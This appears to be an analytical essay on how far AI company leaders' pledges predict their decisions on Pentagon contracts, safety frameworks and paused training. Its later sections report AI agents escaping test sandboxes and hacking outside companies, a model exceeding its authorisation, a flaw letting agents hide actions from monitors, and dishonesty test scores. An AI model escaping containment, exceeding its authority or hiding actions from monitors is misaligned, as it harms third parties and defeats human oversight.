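Hassabis took his earliest known stand on military AI in the 2014 sale of DeepMind to Google. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) says Google bought the company on an explicit promise that nobody would use its AI for military or weapons purposes. The sale agreement is not public, so outsiders know of this condition only from later accounts. If the accounts are right, this was also his riskiest stand, because he could have got a lower price or lost the sale, whereas he risked nothing comparable by signing a pledge.

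Google later worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google said its part was for "non-offensive purposes", according to The Straits Times' *Google allows Pentagon to use its AI in classified military work*. TechSpot reported that in 2018 more than 4,600 employees signed a petition against the contract and at least 13 resigned. Google decided not to renew it. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* valued the contract at a few million dollars, so Google gave up very little revenue to end the protest.

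That June, Pichai published the AI Principles. In the passages Turner quotes, Google said it would not build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people or directly help others to do so, or for surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Pichai wrote that Google would continue to work with armed forces in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

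Google dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract that October. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required security certifications. If Google expected to lose anyway, it gave up little by withdrawing.

Hassabis signed the pledge about six weeks after Pichai published the principles. Google had already ruled out weapons by then, and thousands of his colleagues had demanded that it do so. His signature was therefore about as weak as evidence of his personal values as the easy statement of concern in the earlier example. Signing in 2017, while Google was working on Maven, would have been much stronger evidence.

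### Hassabis's reasons for removing the limits

In February 2025 Google removed both limits. Its new principles instead call for "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Hassabis announced the change in *Responsible AI*, a post he wrote with James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president. They wrote that countries are competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies that share democratic values should help democracies support national security.

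In an interview that month, Hassabis gave two reasons for the shift, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said that capable models, including Chinese and open-source ones, were now widely available. He also said that Western democratic values were under threat, so Google was "duty bound" to help where it was "uniquely suited", for example in defending against cyber and biological attacks. He said he still thought there should be no lethal autonomous weapons, although some countries were building them, and that "our values and our intent has not changed".

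Both circumstances Hassabis cited are real and had changed since 2018. They could lead a reasonable person to favour more military work, but they don't explain why Google needed to remove these particular limits. The 2018 principles already allowed cybersecurity work for armed forces and did not prevent Google from defending people against a biological attack. Google could have done the work he described while keeping its ban on weapons. The wide availability of models also weakens his case a little, because armed forces that can buy from many suppliers need Google less.

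Hassabis's claim that Google's values had not changed is also hard to accept as it stands. The old principles named uses that Google would refuse. Under the new ones, he told Axios, the benefits must "substantially outweigh" the risks. Turner objects that a principle has to commit its holder in advance, because people can usually persuade themselves later that the benefits are large enough. Weighing benefits against risks is still a principle of a kind, but it gives a forecaster very little help in predicting what Google will do. Hassabis may well have meant that his aims were the same and only his view of the world had changed. If so, his words are still evidence that he changed his mind about what Google should refuse.

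### The classified agreement

Google had accepted the "all lawful uses" clause for unclassified work before it began talks about classified networks. At a DeepMind staff meeting in January 2026, Hassabis said he was comfortable with Google's position and that it made sense to support democratically elected governments, according to TechSpot. In late April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini, its main AI model, on classified work for "any lawful government purpose".

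Google's agreement with the Pentagon says Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". According to Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI pointed out that "should not" creates no enforceable duty. The agreement also gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that Google must adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

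These terms look weaker than OpenAI's, since OpenAI says it keeps full control of its safeguards and won a contractual limit on surveillance. But Bullock warned that OpenAI had published a smaller part of its contract, so the unpublished parts may undermine its assurances. Google told critics that it provided only access to its commercial models, with no custom development, and that it remained committed to a "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

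Whether the agreement breaks the 2018 pledge depends on what "support" means. No public evidence shows that anyone has used Gemini to run an autonomous weapon, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current models are too large and slow to put inside a drone. Hassabis could argue that selling a general tool supports such weapons no more than selling electricity to an arms factory does. Turner thinks this defence fails, because Google supplies its best AI to a customer that wants autonomous weapons, and Google has given up the means to find out how the customer uses it. Google's duty to adjust safety filters strengthens Turner's case, since an electricity company doesn't change its product to suit the factory. Still, the pledge predates the sale of general-purpose models like Gemini, and it doesn't say how remote a contribution must be to stop counting as support.

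Google had refused more specific weapons work two months earlier. It had advanced in a $100 million Pentagon contest for software that lets a commander direct a swarm of drones by voice. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review. The prize was small for a company with more than $400 billion in annual revenue. But Google didn't publicise the refusal and told the government that it lacked resources, so a wish for good publicity can't explain the decision. Google seems to have still partly followed its 2018 limit on weapons after removing the text. The records don't show whether Hassabis had any part in the decision.

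### How far the head of a subsidiary can bind the parent

Hassabis had the most power over Google before he worked there, when he could make a condition part of DeepMind's sale. After the sale, he and the other sellers would have had to enforce any such condition against their own employer, and the two sides could have agreed to drop it at any time. A promise about DeepMind's technology also became hard to apply in 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI group. The combined laboratory builds Gemini, which Google's cloud business sells to governments and other customers.

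DeepMind's founders tried to keep some independence through a separate legal structure with a partly independent board, but Pichai refused, according to Turner. Hassabis later said that such a board probably wouldn't have done the right thing in a crisis, and that he preferred to rely on trust and having a say in decisions. He may sincerely have learned this from experience, but it's also the easiest view to hold after losing the argument.

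Google DeepMind's signature on the pledge bound Google even less than Hassabis's sale condition did. A division can refuse to build a weapon, but it can't control what another division lets a customer do with a finished product. Hassabis has far less of what researchers call managerial discretion than a founder who controls his company's votes. But he could have objected publicly, asked Pichai for binding terms or threatened to resign, and his departure would have hurt Google badly.

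Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and another signer of the pledge, dissented publicly and kept his job. In February 2026 he wrote that mass surveillance violates the Constitution, and in March he signed a court brief supporting Anthropic after it refused the Pentagon's terms. He left in August. Turner says that Pichai tried to keep him and that no public information connects his departure to the Pentagon. Dean's example suggests that Hassabis could have criticised the agreement without losing his post, though it doesn't show that he could have stopped it.

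Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote a 25-page proposal that would have allowed missile defence but ruled out autonomous targeting without human control. It would also have set up a review body whose advice Google could override only by telling its AI staff. On 1 April he sent it to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy officials evaluate it. Turner says they never did, and that he heard a few weeks later that Google had signed the agreement. Hassabis was at least willing to have the idea examined, but there is no sign that he pressed for an answer. Turner is a critic who resigned over the agreement, and he couldn't see what Hassabis said to Pichai in private.

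### The employees' letters and a forecast from inside Google

In late April, more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work. The signers included over 20 directors and vice-presidents, according to The Next Web. By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures. Google signed the agreement anyway and didn't announce it to its staff.

The 2026 protest was much smaller than the one in 2018, relative to the size of the company. About 5% of Alphabet's roughly 85,000 employees supported the Maven petition, while about 0.5% of roughly 190,000 supported the 2026 letter. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise. Some employees had not heard of the letter. Pichai adopted the 2018 limits under strong pressure and dropped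 them after that pressure had faded, so they may have reflected what the staff would tolerate more than what he believed.

Resignations continued after the agreement. *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director left in June. Two DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori objected to Google's work for the Israeli and American armed forces. She told the BBC that colleagues were afraid to speak, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Google said it had safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation. These people gave up good jobs, which is strong evidence of their own values but not much evidence of Hassabis's.

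Before Google signed, senior managers assured employees that the leadership cared about these issues and wouldn't accept the Pentagon's terms. Turner, also inside the company, predicted in a March memo that Google would give in. He cited its many government contracts, its exposure to antitrust cases, its record of complying with the government when less was at stake, and the vagueness of its new principles. He was right, and Transformer separately reported the managers' assurances, so the comparison doesn't rest only on his memory. The managers knew Hassabis and Pichai far better than outsiders do, and their trust in the leaders' values made their forecast worse.

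The leaders' latest statements supported Turner's view. By 2025 Hassabis had publicly defended dropping the limits, and in January 2026 he said again that he was comfortable. The pledge was a poor guide because it was old and had required little sacrifice from him. His lack of power explains much of the agreement, since Google's cloud business and its chief executive made the decision, but not all of it, because he had spent a year defending the policy that made the agreement possible. Suleyman's position at Microsoft is similar, but much less is known about what he did there. Microsoft filed its own brief supporting Anthropic, but Google did not, although Turner had urged it to.

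### Musk's pause letter

Musk signed another Future of Life Institute letter in March 2023, asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. He had registered xAI in Nevada about two weeks before the letter appeared, and he announced the company in July.

Musk could keep to the pause without giving anything up, because xAI had no model to stop training. The pause would have held back OpenAI and perhaps Google while he hired researchers and bought chips. xAI released its first model, Grok, that November. By the company's own tests it was weaker than GPT-4, so xAI didn't break the letter's terms.

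In July 2023 Musk gave a reason for starting xAI. He said that he would pause the most advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so xAI would try to build it well. Anthropic's founders make a similar argument. But Musk registered xAI before anyone could know whether the laboratories would agree to pause, so the failure of the letter calling for a pause can't have been what made him start.

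Musk deserves more credit for supporting SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. He backed it in August 2024, when OpenAI opposed it and xAI was building models it would have covered. The governor vetoed the bill, so Musk never had to comply with it. Still, supporting a law that would bind his own company is better evidence of concern than asking his rivals to stop.

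### xAI's terms and SpaceX's contracts

xAI obtained its own Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, in July 2025. By 23 February 2026 it had agreed to let the armed forces use Grok in classified systems and had accepted the "all lawful use" standard, a defence official told Axios for *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Hegseth met Amodei the next day. xAI didn't answer questions about the deal, and there is no public record of Musk asking for limits on autonomous weapons or surveillance.

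That same month Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, agreed to merge with xAI in a deal that valued the two at $1.25 trillion. In April 2025 the US Space Force had awarded SpaceX 28 launches over several years at an expected price of about $5.9 billion, almost 30 times the maximum value of xAI's contract. SpaceX also provides communications and intelligence systems to the armed forces. If refusing the clause had created even a 4% chance of losing the launches, the expected loss would have been about $236 million, more than the whole AI contract. Trump had already threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts during a public quarrel in June 2025.

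SpaceX and xAI also entered the drone-swarm contest that Google left. The Pentagon selected them to compete, and they expected to work on the entire project, according to Manson's *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*. OpenAI limited its part to turning spoken commands into digital instructions. Anthropic also submitted a proposal, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). That is consistent with Amodei's support for partly autonomous weapons, and he was not among the DeepMind founders and company heads who signed the 2018 pledge. The later reports of Google's and Anthropic's bids contradict Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), which called xAI the only bidder among the frontier laboratories.

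The contest comes closer to breaking Musk's pledge than anything Google is known to have done. Its early stages involve only software, but later ones cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". A defence official said the work would affect how lethal the systems are. A swarm that picks its own human targets after a general order would break the pledge, but it would be allowed if a commander had to approve each target. Which kind the Pentagon wants is unclear from the published description of the contest.

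Lack of power is a poor explanation for why Musk did not keep the pledge, since he can outvote everyone else at SpaceX. The government had strong leverage over his business, but he was wealthy enough to accept the loss. In November 2024 he wrote that drones had made crewed fighter jets obsolete, which may explain his interest in swarms, but he has not explained why a machine should now be allowed to decide to kill, or said that he still opposes it. The explanation that fits him best is that he made the pledge when it cost him nothing, because neither SpaceX nor Tesla, his car company, was building such weapons in 2018, and did not keep it once doing so became expensive.

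### xAI's safety documents

Musk has warned about dangerous AI for more than a decade. If his stated values guide xAI, the company should at least publish documents explaining how it tests for danger, since these take little work to produce. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. xAI published an eight-page draft on time, but the draft applied only to unspecified future models. The company said it would issue a revised version within three months.

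xAI missed that deadline. On 9 July 2025 it released Grok 4, which it called the most intelligent model in the world, without the usual report on safety tests. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission. They worked for competitors, but their own companies did publish such reports, though sometimes late. xAI published both the finished framework and a short report on Grok 4 on 20 August, six weeks after the release and more than three months after the deadline it had set itself.

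The framework sets some measurable limits, but one of them is loose. xAI required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of how often a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as the true answer. Grok 4 scored 43% and passed. Anyone who relied on Musk's talk of truth-seeking AI would have expected a stricter limit.

Musk had none of the excuses available to Hassabis. He controlled the company, no customer or official objected to publication, and a few staff could have finished the documents in weeks. He may have cared more about speed or thought such documents do little for safety, though he hasn't said so. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, so xAI's more recent documents show much more about what the law requires than about what Musk values.

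### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Most of the evidence that would decide between these explanations is in private messages and contracts. The table lists what to look for if a court, a journalist or a former employee makes them public.

| Explanation | Evidence about Hassabis | Evidence about Musk |
|---|---|---|
| He changed his mind for stated reasons | Messages from before February 2025 in which he argues for weapons work itself, and not only for cyber and biological defence | A statement from before the drone contest that the 2018 pledge was wrong or out of date |
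| He lacked the power to hold the line | Records showing that he asked Pichai for binding terms and lost | Officials threatening SpaceX's contracts unless xAI accepted the clause |
| The pledge cost nothing when he signed it | No objection from him at any stage, even where Google had little to lose | xAI accepting the clause without asking for any limits, before SpaceX's contracts were at stake |

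A threat against SpaceX would reduce Musk's responsibility but not remove it, because Amodei was also threatened and refused. The most useful record for judging Hassabis would be his reply, if he sent one, to the policy officials who had Turner's proposal. There will also be new evidence whenever the Pentagon asks Google to loosen a safety filter under their agreement. Hassabis's laboratory trains the models, so its engineers would probably have to make the change, and he would have to decide whether to tell them to.

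## Withheld releases and paused training in 2026

The Pentagon's terms forced AI leaders to decide what they would let a customer do. They also have to decide when a model is safe enough to sell and whether it is safe to start training the next one. A company that withholds a finished model loses sales, but its researchers can still use it. If it delays training, it falls behind in building more capable models, which Anthropic wanted to avoid when it dropped its pledge to pause. In 2026 companies delayed both releases and training, mostly after AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into other organisations' computers.

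### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs, but released only a small version. It said people might use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages, then the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about Anthropic, notes that Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2. Jack Clark, another future founder of Anthropic, ran OpenAI's policy work.

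OpenAI gave up very little in the nine-month delay, because it had no products to sell, and the delay brought it a lot of attention, so it is weak evidence of anyone's values. Anthropic gave up more in 2022, when it kept the first Claude for research and let OpenAI release ChatGPT first. Anthropic began selling Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. That reason is consistent with a wish not to speed up the race, but it also means that Anthropic stopped holding back once its lead had shrunk.

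### Mythos

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 because it was skilled at hacking. *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Mythos had already found thousands of unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of the delay.

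Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos before the summer's break-ins, so they can't explain the decision. The company went four months without general sales of its best model, which was a real sacrifice, though the estimate of its size comes from Amodei, who was defending his record at the time. He also had a selfish reason to wait, because the public would have blamed Anthropic if criminals had used Mythos in a major attack. Some outsiders had access to the model despite the delay. The National Security Agency reportedly had it, and Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access on the day Anthropic announced it.

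### The summer's break-ins

AI companies test how well their models can hack by setting them tasks inside a sandbox, a group of computers meant to be cut off from the internet. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from one and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI was responsible.

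Similar cases soon emerged at other companies. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta's Muse model hacked another company after a faulty set-up in a test by Irregular, a security start-up, let it reach the internet. KTVU dates that case to 5 August. Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it. These incidents were similar enough that we can compare the leaders' responses.

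Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety because an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox. For two weeks, the company stopped the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. It began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September. The framework slowed OpenAI down, but the company invoked it only after the Hugging Face attack.

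Later in September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and running its most capable models internally for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it moved the work to offline systems, which it describes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, and had teams of agents try to break out of them. Some succeeded by exploiting previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming on 1 October.

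OpenAI itself decided when it was ready to resume training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

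During the September pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU, and in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorisation. This was probably the most expensive of OpenAI's decisions, because Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and thezvi judged it clearly the best model available until OpenAI's next ones arrived.

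Holding back a nearly finished model while a competitor sells a similar one would be strong evidence of principle in Amodei, and it should count for Altman too. But the evidence is weaker because OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. After that, even an opportunist in Altman's position would have hesitated to sell a model that exceeds its instructions, because customers might leave and victims might sue.

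Anthropic's immediate response was narrower. In August it said it had halted hacking tests run with outside partners and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. The August break-in is a plausible cause, but the order of events alone doesn't prove it.

| Decision | Stated reason | Length | What came first |
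|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos | Its skill at hacking | February to June | Anthropic's own assessment |
| OpenAI pauses training in August | A model escaped its sandbox | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | An incident that the victim detected |
| Anthropic halts some tests and training | Break-ins during tests | Several weeks | Incidents that Anthropic found in a review |
| OpenAI pauses training in September | A model reached the internet | 11 days | An incident inside OpenAI |
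| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | It exceeded its authority in tests | Open-ended | Internal tests and researchers' concerns |
| Meta delays a Muse model | Safety and security | Unclear | Possibly the August break-in |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | Theft of the model, and alignment | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), which could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The other was his worry that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet, potentially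 causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that period were too weak to deceive people or act on their own. He argued that researchers can now study these failures directly, so an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. This is a reasonable argument about research on models, but it ignores other uses of time, such as passing laws. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own 2023 pledge to pause.

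Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators such as METR employee-level access to check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support because competition law makes such agreements risky. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two would let companies slow down together "without sacrificing commercial advantage", in his words, so they would not test whether anyone was willing to make a sacrifice.

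*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies eventually signed, used the phrase before Amodei did. It asked the US government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research, and said that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signers included Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Many researchers at Anthropic and its rivals thus already wanted what Amodei was asking for.

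The other leaders mostly welcomed the essay. Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, according to Yeni Safak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" and linked it to Google DeepMind's proposal for an industry standards body. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Zuckerberg disagreed. He implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and cited Meta's delay of Muse.

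Only Altman's reply contained a promise. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither he nor Musk endorsed Amodei's whole plan. Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That is a much weaker proposal than the one he had just called right, because Amodei mainly fears what happens inside the companies while they develop models.

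Musk also had a financial reason to be polite to Anthropic. His company has agreed to supply it with computing power for up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Like the pause letter he signed in 2023, his words in support of restraint did not commit him to anything.

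The companies have only partly kept their promise about evaluators. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have staff inside Anthropic. But *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says the companies are withholding some of the access they promised evaluators, to protect trade secrets. Tech Trenches reports one finding that supports Amodei's first concern. After more than two months inside Anthropic, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

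### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus with American regulators six weeks after the essay. In the prospectus, thezvi found the condition that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, which matches the essay. Amodei had also written in the essay that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement very carefully, "if at all", which is harder to reconcile with the prospectus. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic's core business plan depends on achieving it, and the company told investors that it would otherwise lose to its rivals.

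Anthropic also warned that self-improving models could pass hidden flaws on to their successors, and that new models might arrive too fast for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

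Amodei may honestly hold the views in both documents, that Anthropic must pursue self-improvement because its rivals will, and that everyone would be better off if a law slowed them all. He gave a similar reason for taking Gulf money and for dropping the pause. The prospectus is still the better guide for forecasting, because it describes what Anthropic expects to do if no such law passes.

Anthropic did, however, slow its own research a little without waiting for others to do the same. It disclosed that it had recently delayed a new model's pre-training, the first and longest stage of building it, by more than a month to guard against theft of its weights, the numbers that determine how the model works (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026)). It also warned that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly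 than those of less cautious rivals, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

### A delay in training

On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced what was almost certainly the same delay. Pre-training of the next model would start in January instead of November, or later if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment (making the model behave as people intend). According to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he said no incident had prompted the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue, or a substantial part of its lead, for its mission.

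Some reports mixed up three separate decisions. Johnson described a six-week delay to a model's release, but the six-week delay was to pre-training. Anthropic had also paused the general release of some new models until it improved its filters against misuse, and had limited its employees' use of another. It had released updates to Mythos and another model, Fable, as recently as 9 November, so customers had not yet missed much.

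Anthropic put people and money into the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 employees, including senior technical leaders, from building models to safety and security, after moving dozens in earlier months. It had also fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Anthropic would not have needed to reassign so many scarce researchers if it only wanted publicity.

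Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. OpenAI's two pauses total 25 days, or about a quarter of such a lead, though its largest planned run was delayed longer and OpenAI gave up more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

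The financial cost is harder to estimate. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak, so delaying a model is expensive. Anthropic earned about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter of 2026. If the next model would raise sales by 10%, releasing it six weeks late would cost roughly $800 million. The actual cost could be much lower, because staff and computers can do other work in the meantime, and Anthropic may make up some of the time later.

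Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. This is weak evidence of what investors thought a delay would cost, because the delay was already in the prospectus and index funds had to buy the stock that day. The index provider MSCI was adding it to its global indexes, as Tech Trenches notes.

Tech Trenches makes a stronger objection, that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training starts. But a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk, so Anthropic very probably did postpone something. The prospectus also gives a less flattering reason than the essay, which is to protect the model's weights from theft. An owner who cared only about profit would protect them too, because stolen weights would give Anthropic's main product to a competitor or a foreign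 state. The work on alignment is better evidence of Amodei's values, but Anthropic may have added it to the explanation later.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and his view that companies can't slow down on their own explains the gap. But in October, according to Tech Trenches, Politico reported on a weaker draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting to Congress. It would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state safety rules. Two days later, Anthropic said it would revise the provision on state rules, and Amodei's November essay opposed overriding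 state laws in most areas.

These steps did not satisfy Anthropic's critics in the AI safety movement. Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory, and that more than 100 people protested outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. Anthropic had disclosed its decision to delay training in October, before both events, but the decision to write an essay about the delay may have come afterwards.

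### Meta's open models

Zuckerberg's best-known principle was about how to release a model, not when. In July 2024 he argued that companies should publish their models' weights for anyone to download, because many people could then inspect the models and no single company would control them. He also argued that giving models away did not reduce Meta's revenue, because the company did not depend on selling access to them.

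In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the successor to its open Llama models, without publishing the weights. Although the 2024 essay supported open releases, Zuckerberg had not firmly promised to continue them. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta would stop releasing models openly if their abilities changed in a way that made it irresponsible, and he repeated the caution in 2025.

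Zuckerberg may have withheld Muse Spark's weights because the model was dangerous, a condition he had stated in advance, or because Meta had spent heavily and now had something worth charging for, in which case he kept to the principle of open release only while it suited Meta. The commercial explanation fits the business reason he gave for open release in 2024, which stops applying once a company wants to sell access. Meta has not abandoned open release, since it published the weights of Muse Glimmer in August, and Zuckerberg then urged the government to make open release easier. Test results showing that Muse Spark had dangerous abilities that Muse Glimmer lacked would support the safety explanation.

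### Did different values lead to different decisions?

After the break-ins, Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg all delayed releases or training, although Altman had argued for broad distribution, Amodei for caution at the frontier and Zuckerberg for openness. A forecaster could have predicted short pauses from the break-ins alone, because any manager would want to stop a model from hacking other companies. A pause after a public incident is therefore weaker evidence of a leader's values than turning down a valuable contract, and closer to signing a statement of concern.

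Statements since then have added little. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other companies to say the same. According to Tech Trenches, Altman and Brockman gave no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement. Amodei wrote in his essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find that out.

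The leaders differed more when they acted before anything had gone wrong in public or without a new incident. Anthropic withheld Mythos months before the break-ins and delayed training its next model although, by Amodei's account, nothing had forced it to. His writings would have helped a forecaster predict both decisions. The delay also weakens the earlier finding that Anthropic keeps its principles only when they don't slow its research. But Anthropic made both decisions while it appeared to have the best model in the industry, which is when its own rules call for the most caution and when a company can most easily be cautious.

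## What outsiders can see and where they go wrong

Outsiders can't verify most of what AI companies say about delayed training and shelved models. They have to judge leaders' values from what companies publish, what employees leak or describe, and what courts force people to disclose. Before relying on any statement from these sources, they should ask what the person who made it stood to lose if it was false.

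### What a false statement would cost

The table runs from the cheapest falsehoods to the most expensive.

| Evidence | What a false statement could cost its author | What usually stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and essays | Embarrassment, if anyone notices | Nearly everything about motives |
| Leaked memos | The trust of staff who know the facts | Whether the author expected a leak |
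| Staff testimony | A career, shares or a lawsuit | Grudges, a new employer's interests, and events the person never saw |
| Contracts | Termination or damages | Whether anyone obeys or enforces the terms |
| Securities filings | Lawsuits from investors and penalties from regulators | Aims and predictions, which lawyers hedge |
| Sworn evidence | Prosecution for perjury | Opinions, forecasts and second-hand knowledge |

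The order is only a starting point, because a penalty for lying makes some claims more reliable than others. When Sutskever testified that he had written a memo accusing Altman of lying, the oath made it very likely that he had written one, but it did much less to support the accusations, many of which were second-hand. Anthropic's estimate that it could lose billions of dollars was also submitted to a court as evidence, but a forecast isn't perjury just because it turns out to be wrong.

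Leaked memos vary even more in how far they can be trusted. A chief executive who writes to thousands of employees has to expect reporters to read the message, just as Amodei and Michael could expect a court to read their emails. Altman's memo about his red lines was only slightly more private than a press release. Amodei's memo on Gulf money deserves more trust, because he admitted that the investment would enrich dictators and had no reason to invent that.

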